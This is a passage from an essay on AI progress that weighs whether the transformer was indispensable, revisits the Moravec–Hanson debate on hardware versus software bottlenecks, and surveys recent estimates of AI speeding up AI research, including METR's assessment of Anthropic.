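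Both teams used the same training settings for every version, which favours the standard design because people chose those settings to suit it. Even so, the results suggest that many similar designs work about as well as the transformer, so its inventors did not have to find one exact arrangement.

More distantly related designs did worse, at least in 2022. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters each. The table gives scores for four of the designs on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

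| Design | Smallest (16 to 19 million parameters) | Medium (210 to 224 million) | Largest (2.2 to 2.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 56.9 | 74.0 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer, found by automatic search | 57.1 | 70.5 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolution | 51.3 | 63.6 | 64.1 |
| Performer, a cheaper form of attention | 48.8 | 53.4 | – |

Overall, the plain transformer improved the most as models grew, though it was not the best at every size. MLP-Mixer, which had come close to the others on images, scaled poorly on language. A substitute that works on one kind of data or in a small test may therefore fail on other data or at a larger scale.

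But a poor result for an early version does not rule out a whole approach. Performer is a type of linear attention, in which computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that an improved version scaled about as well as standard attention in image models. Today's recurrent networks are closely related to linear attention.

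### Inventions made more than once

Another test is whether several people made the same invention independently. If they did, losing any one of them would have delayed it only until the next person succeeded.

Backpropagation is the best example of an invention that didn't depend on any one person. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, Paul Werbos described it in 1974, and several groups rediscovered it in the mid-1980s. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. The idea still took about 16 years to catch on, mainly because researchers had little reason to use it. Many had given up on neural networks, and the computers of the time could train only small ones.

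Skip connections have a similar history. Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock connected each layer of a small network directly to all the later ones in 1988. The LSTM of 1997 does something similar over time, since it adds new information to a memory that otherwise passes on nearly unchanged. In May 2015 Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber applied this idea to layers in the highway network:

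output = g × F(*x*) + (1 − g) × *x*

The network learns the gate *g*, which controls how much of the input changes. The residual network followed seven months later and dropped the gate. Kaiming He and his colleagues knew about highway networks, so they did not discover the idea independently. Even without the residual network, though, researchers could have used highway networks to train very deep networks.

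These examples make it less likely that AI depended on a few irreplaceable people. They cannot show that every necessary idea is discovered quickly, because historians have no record of important ideas that everyone has missed.

### The hardware lottery

An idea may also go unused because the available machines run it badly. In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because ordinary processors performed operations one after another. They began to succeed when researchers discovered that chips designed for video games were good at the multiplications that networks need.

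The transformer had a similar advantage over the LSTM, and designers of newer networks plan for the chips from the start. Lahoti and colleagues calculated that when Mamba generates text, it does about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory. The Nvidia chip they used can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so most of its computing capacity is idle. They therefore designed a version of Mamba-3 that does up to four times as many operations while generating text at a similar speed.

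Hooker's account mostly supports Moravec and Kurzweil. Backpropagation existed long before machines could show its value, so hardware was the bottleneck in this case. Hooker's account also suggests that the transformer succeeded partly because of the chips available in 2017, and that other chips might have favoured another design.

But it weakens their way of measuring hardware. Moravec counted instructions per second, as if every kind of computer were equally useful, yet the graphics card that Cireşan and colleagues used trained networks 40 times faster than an ordinary processor of the same period. A critic can also argue that today's chips may run the best idea badly, so making them faster would do little to reveal it. Hooker worried about this because chips specialised for current methods make other methods more expensive to try.

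### How long would progress have waited without the transformer?

A rough upper estimate of the delay assumes that developers had kept using the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing it with an early transformer made training 352 times more compute-efficient for a typical notable model of 2023. If developers had still multiplied their training compute by 4.1 every year, they would have matched that gain in about four years. If they had kept their budgets constant and relied on compute per dollar doubling every two years, they would have needed about 17 years.

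Neither figure is a forecast of what would have happened. The 352-fold gain is very uncertain, and counting operations understates the LSTM's disadvantage, because it would have taken longer to train on parallel chips than the number of operations implies. Developers also increased their spending so quickly partly because transformers kept improving, and they would probably have spent less if the results had been weaker.

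On the other hand, it seems unlikely that everyone would have kept using the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left later recurrent designs such as xLSTM out of their comparison. By 2017 researchers were already looking for designs that made better use of parallel chips. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent translation program in 2014. One month before the transformer appeared, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation program that combined attention with convolution and used no recurrence. Some of the ideas in today's recurrent networks are older still. Peng and colleagues trace their model's method of updating its memory to a learning rule from 1960 and to work by Schmidhuber in 1992.

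Mamba and xLSTM might not have been easy to build in 2018, though. Their designers had years of experience with large transformers to draw on. Mamba-3's overall layout comes from Llama, a transformer, and the Olmo hybrid is a transformer with some of its layers replaced. These networks show that other designs can work, but not that researchers would have found them as early without the transformer to learn from and compete with.

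The evidence therefore strongly suggests that language models could have become capable without the transformer, but it is not enough to reliably estimate the delay. The delay might have been a year or two if a rival architecture had soon appeared, or more than a decade if none had and spending had stayed low. A short delay would have made little difference to forecasts like Moravec's, which named a decade rather than a year.

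## Does cheap computing speed up the discovery of AI software?

Even if several inventions could have served the same purpose as the transformer, someone had to find one of them. Moravec gave no separate date for software because he believed faster computers speed up this search. This is the optimists' main reply to the software bottleneck objection, and Hanson questioned it closely in March 1998. The exchange ended with a request for a formula that economists have only recently tried to estimate.

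### Fields that kept pace with hardware

Moravec's evidence came from fields where programs had improved along with computers, such as chess, speech recognition and image analysis. For robot vision, Moravec put the speed needed at 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Some programs could already find objects in a cluttered bin and lacked only speed. They took about an hour at 10 MIPS, but would take under four seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

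Hanson replied that these fields were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided them because they thought slow processors were the obstacle there. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and they attributed slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge someone would have to encode. If they were right, the success of chess programs was no reason to expect faster computers to help with language or common sense.

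Moravec answered that human intuition needs both enormous speed and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson then asked whether hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge too. Moravec didn't answer directly, but he agreed that bigger AI systems would need much more data gathering and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

Deep learning later removed much of the distinction. The best-known attempt to supply knowledge in the 1990s was Cyc, which Bostrom describes as an encyclopedia-like system that people had been filling with facts and rules of thumb for over a decade. Language models absorbed far more by training on text, which takes a great deal of computing power but doesn't require people to enter facts. Fields that had seemed to lack knowledge therefore began to benefit from faster computers. But the text came from people who had put it on the web for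 other reasons. Hanson's doubt still applies to skills that nobody has recorded, because faster computers have less to learn from.

### Ten researchers with supercomputers

Hanson also asked whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, a funding agency could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. Hanson asked whether Moravec recommended that.

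Moravec calculated that moving all the equipment to 1% of AI laboratories would give each of them 100 times the computing power, an advantage of about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. He had also found a powerful machine hard to use. In 1992 he tried about six ways of fitting a robot program onto a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors linked in a grid, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, twice the speed of his desktop computer. The program did not suit the machine, as in Hooker's hardware lottery.

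When pressed again, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second. But he still considered computing power the limiting factor under the conditions of 1998. Four days later he sent a simple model of what he meant.

In the model, a researcher costs $100,000 a year and so does a workstation. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The computer must therefore become a million times more powerful, which takes about 20 doublings. If each researcher has *k* times as much to spend on machines, the wait is

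years = log₂(1,000,000 / *k*)

The last column of the table multiplies Moravec's researchers by his years.

| Researchers | Yearly machine cost for each | Hardware ready | Researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | year 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | $200,000 | year 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | $800,000 | year 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | $10 million | year 14 | 140 |

Spending on machines is $100 million a year in every row, so firing researchers only concentrates the same computing power in fewer, larger machines. Spending the saved salaries on hardware would give each of the ten remaining researchers a machine worth about $20 million, but would bring the date forward by only one more year.

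Moravec did not believe that ten people could do the job. Discoveries depend partly on luck, he wrote, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". By his figures, the thousand would put in 143 times as many researcher-years as the ten. The ten would also have much less computing for experiments, because machines double in power each year and the same budget therefore provides about 64 times as much total computing by year 20 as by year 14. Their AI would at first run only on a $10 million machine. That machine would take another six or seven years to fall to $100,000, so ordinary users would get the AI at about the same time in either case.

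Hanson called this the start of a model. It gave a date for the hardware but assumed that researchers would finish the software by then. To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many trials the discovery needs, what each one costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. An economic "production function", a formula for the rate of successful trials given the machines and people available, would be better still.

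Hanson added that if researchers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day hardware became cheap enough. In Moravec's model, half of the computing over 20 years arrives in the last year. The plan would fail because people duplicate one another's work and many discoveries build on earlier ones.

### How more computing could produce better programs

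Computing power helps researchers most directly by letting them run more and larger experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computing power that researchers used to develop the methods behind modern language models. All the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on one machine with eight graphics chips. At full speed, that machine could do them in less than a week. A leading supercomputer of 1998 would have needed more than a year, and the home computer in Moravec's forecast about 2,500 years. Faster chips let a small team find out quickly that the transformer worked, though the team still had to come up with the idea.

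Computing power can also replace some of the insight a program would otherwise need. Moravec observed that the best vision programs at 1 MIPS were finely hand-crafted, because programmers had no instructions to waste. At 100 MIPS, a program could evaluate many possibilities using many adjustable numbers, and learning set those numbers better than "overburdened programmers" could. One of his examples was Sphinx II, a 1992 speech recogniser that learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

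Bostrom's range of estimates for the brain's computing power also shows how faster hardware can substitute for efficient software. The low estimate assumes programs as efficient as those Moravec assumed, while the high estimate, a thousand times greater, allows for simulating every neuron separately. The difference is ten doublings, which would take 10 to 15 years at the rates of hardware improvement Bostrom considered. Someone who never discovered the efficient method could wait that long and simulate every neuron instead.

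Waiting would not supply the brain's initial wiring or its learning rules, but Bostrom gave reasons to think these might be fairly simple. In one experiment, scientists redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part became sensitive to visual features. This suggests that different regions share a general way of learning. Bostrom expected faster computers to help neuroscientists work out the rest by running simulations, but he called his date of 2012 "a wild guess". He also admitted that the task would be unexpectedly hard if every mental ability relied on its own complicated inborn design. By 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence arriving by 2033 below 50%.

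Bostrom was more confident about the past. He agreed with Moravec that weak computers had held AI back in the 1970s and 1980s, and concluded that it could not have succeeded then. Weak hardware is enough to explain the failure, but the failure doesn't show that researchers would have developed the software quickly on stronger machines. A critic who thought that both the hardware and the software were inadequate would also have expected AI to fail.

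Cheap computing may also attract more people and money to AI. Moravec recalled that governments spent heavily in the 1960s on AI for automatic translation and managing nuclear war, but that the computers were too weak for any amount of money to compensate. He expected investment to return once machines were good enough to sell, and thought that competition among companies would find the best balance between faster computers and more people, or "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

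The investment did come, although most of it went to language models and much less to robots. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also reported that OpenAI committed about $50 billion for 2026 to computing of all kinds, including running its products. By comparison, Moravec's imaginary research field spent $100 million a year on machines. Better hardware thus produced better software partly by attracting investment from the market, which the growth of chip speeds does not predict. Moravec had treated money as a minor factor because computing power grows only in proportion to spending but exponentially over time.

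### Evolution as a number of trials

Moravec thought trial and error would be enough because it had worked before. He told Hanson that evolution had produced human intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including the failures. He expected robots to repeat in four decades what had taken animals some 400 million years, ten million times as fast.

Moravec did not explain his count, and it is too low if every animal is an experiment. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites an estimate that 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. Moravec may have been counting only the animals in our own line of descent.

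Shulman and Bostrom also found a flaw that a better count would not fix. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets with life, any intelligent beings would still find that evolution had produced them. Evolution's success on Earth therefore does not by itself show that intelligence is easy to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

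How much this weakens Moravec's argument depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. The self-indication assumption holds that a person's own existence favours theories on which more observers exist, and there are more observers if intelligence evolves easily. Those who reject the assumption need evidence unaffected by the bias, such as abilities that evolved separately in several groups of animals. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, without the assumption, the evolutionary record is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the record rules out many of the ways that could be true, so evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

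They then worked out what each trial would cost, a figure Hanson had asked for and Moravec had not given. To judge a new design for a brain, a computer has to grow the brain and let it learn and act. The calculation for simple simulated neurons is:

- 10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons each = 10²⁴ neurons, or about 10²⁵ with other animals
- 10²⁵ neurons × 1,000 operations per second for each = 10²⁸ operations per second
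- 10²⁸ × 10⁹, to fit a billion years into one = 10³⁷ operations per second

Shulman and Bostrom's range runs from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶. Computing power was growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, and at that rate it would take about a century to reach the bottom of the range. An engineer could greatly reduce the computing power needed by selecting directly for intelligence and skipping whatever evolution did for other purposes, such as fighting parasites. But the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they found no good basis for choosing.

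Moravec's 10¹⁸ trials were therefore not a useful estimate of how much computing the search for a mind would take. Developers have not had to repeat evolution, because training calculates which way to adjust each parameter. They have still used trial and error to find good network designs and training methods, and economists have tried to supply Hanson's formula for that search.

### A production function for AI research

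Such a formula has to specify how easily computing power can replace researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, laboratories use σ% more computing per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like drivers and taxis, and the scarcer input limits how much research gets done.

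Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used a standard formula of this kind. With *K* for research computing, *L* for research labour and γ for the weight on computing, research effort is

F(*K*, *L*) = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table shows two cases in which both inputs have equal weight and research effort starts at 1. The last column corresponds to Moravec's ten researchers, who have the same total computing as the original thousand.

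| σ | 100 times the computing, same researchers | Same computing, a hundredth of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

If σ is 2.58, cheap computing greatly helps discovery, and ten researchers could do a third of the work of a thousand. If σ is zero, more computing doesn't help without more people to use it. To finish six years earlier, the ten researchers would have to work faster than the thousand, and they don't in any row of the table.

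To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the amount of computing per researcher changed as renting computing power became cheaper relative to employing a researcher, which gave σ = 2.58. At that value, a laboratory uses about six times as much computing per researcher when wages double relative to the price of computing.

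Their other version assumes that some experiments are informative only on models close in size to the largest. It replaces the amount of research computing with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to research computing divided by training compute. Although calculations became cheaper, models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages. Laboratories kept devoting a larger share of their spending to computing, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without such experiments. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate was not statistically different from zero.

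The data are too weak to decide between these answers. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted the cost of computing, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it for every three on training in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect they wanted to measure, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

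Epoch AI found a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, when only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and other development. The two ratios may define training differently. An error in the ratio would not affect the estimates if the ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

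Epoch AI's figure also shows how much more computing it takes to find a recipe than to follow one. The supercomputer Tianhe-1A could have trained Olmicro in about a year if someone had supplied the recipe. If Olmicro's developers had divided their computing as OpenAI did, the same machine would have needed about ten years for the whole project. OpenAI's division of computing is evidence that it considers experiments worth paying for, but it doesn't show how much slower progress would have been with half as many experiments.

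### What known inventions required

Barnett's inventory tests the idea that research needs near-frontier experiments. It covers 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, all for the initial training on text. For each one, Barnett added up the computing that the original paper reported. Researchers limited to the total computing used to train GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, could have developed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no calculation because they rearranged existing calculations to run more efficiently, though testing them could still take a lot of hardware. The tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

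These figures support the view that clever researchers don't need powerful computers. But among innovations that did need substantial computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold, so most of the increase came from larger budgets. If the trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would need 10²⁴ operations, about 25,000 times as many as the transformer did.

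Barnett's method leaves out much of the computing that discovery involves. It counts published experiments but not the failed ideas that came before them, and it often misses later work showing that a method still succeeds in large models. Missing that later work matters especially for the transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues found that most of its advantage appears only at scale. Researchers could invent the transformer with a few days of computing on eight chips, but they needed more to discover how valuable it was. However, researchers with less computing might have designed smaller experiments, so they may have used more than they needed.

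### When computing can be a researcher

Hanson's production function has separate places for machines and for people. AI systems that can do research blur the line between them. Whitfill and Wu write research labour as

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*ᵢ / *c*

Here *H* is the number of human researchers, *K*ᵢ is the computing available to run AI, *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and *c* is the computing needed to run one AI that could replace a researcher. Once such an AI exists, a laboratory can use computing both for experiments and for the labour that designs them. Cheaper hardware would then speed up discovery even if experiments and labour were strict complements, because it would increase both. But if they were strict complements, better software alone could not rapidly accelerate discovery on a fixed stock of chips, because the laboratory would not have enough computing for experiments.

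*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all need doing, in which better AI shrinks the share that only people can do. It deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes them, along with shortages of human labour, computing to run AI researchers, and computing to train new models. When one shortage is relieved, another may then limit progress.

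By 2025, AI systems had begun to make small discoveries about AI software. Whitfill and Wu cite Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which used language models to find algorithms that cut the training time of such models by 1%.

Anthropic's August 2026 result related to the Riemann hypothesis illustrates what a large search involves. Jarred Sumner, the programmer behind the Bun rewrite, who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of small programs, many to check guesses numerically. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens and a new lower bound, but no proof of the hypothesis.

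Hanson would have seen this as buying lottery tickets. But we can't tell from one success how the chance of discovery rises with the amount of computing. Claude could also check its guesses far more easily than an AI researcher can test a new way of training a large model.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of the AI research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models.

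Some researchers used as much as $23,000 of AI a day, according to Udinmwen. At that rate, a year of working days would come to almost $6 million, not far from the $10 million machines that Moravec imagined for his ten researchers. The money now buys something more like assistants than a faster workstation.

These figures measure tasks, and by Brooks's arithmetic the work that agents cannot do limits how much they can speed up research. That work may include the most important decisions, such as which experiment to run. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and presumably held back many they expected the agents to do badly. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

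### Acceleration at Anthropic

Testing whether research as a whole has become faster requires measuring the models it produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

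METR's estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

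*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that training compute had not grown quickly enough to explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, and without it the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

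Outsiders cannot check this reasoning properly. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The results also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where training by trial and error may work best. The assessment measured the effect of AI assistance without separating the contribution of cheaper computing from that of better models.

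Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its safety policy that applies when AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

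Whether the speedup compounds depends partly on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine. If experiments on nearly full-sized models were indispensable, AI researchers would produce more ideas than a laboratory could test, and the supply of chips would again limit the rate of progress. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.
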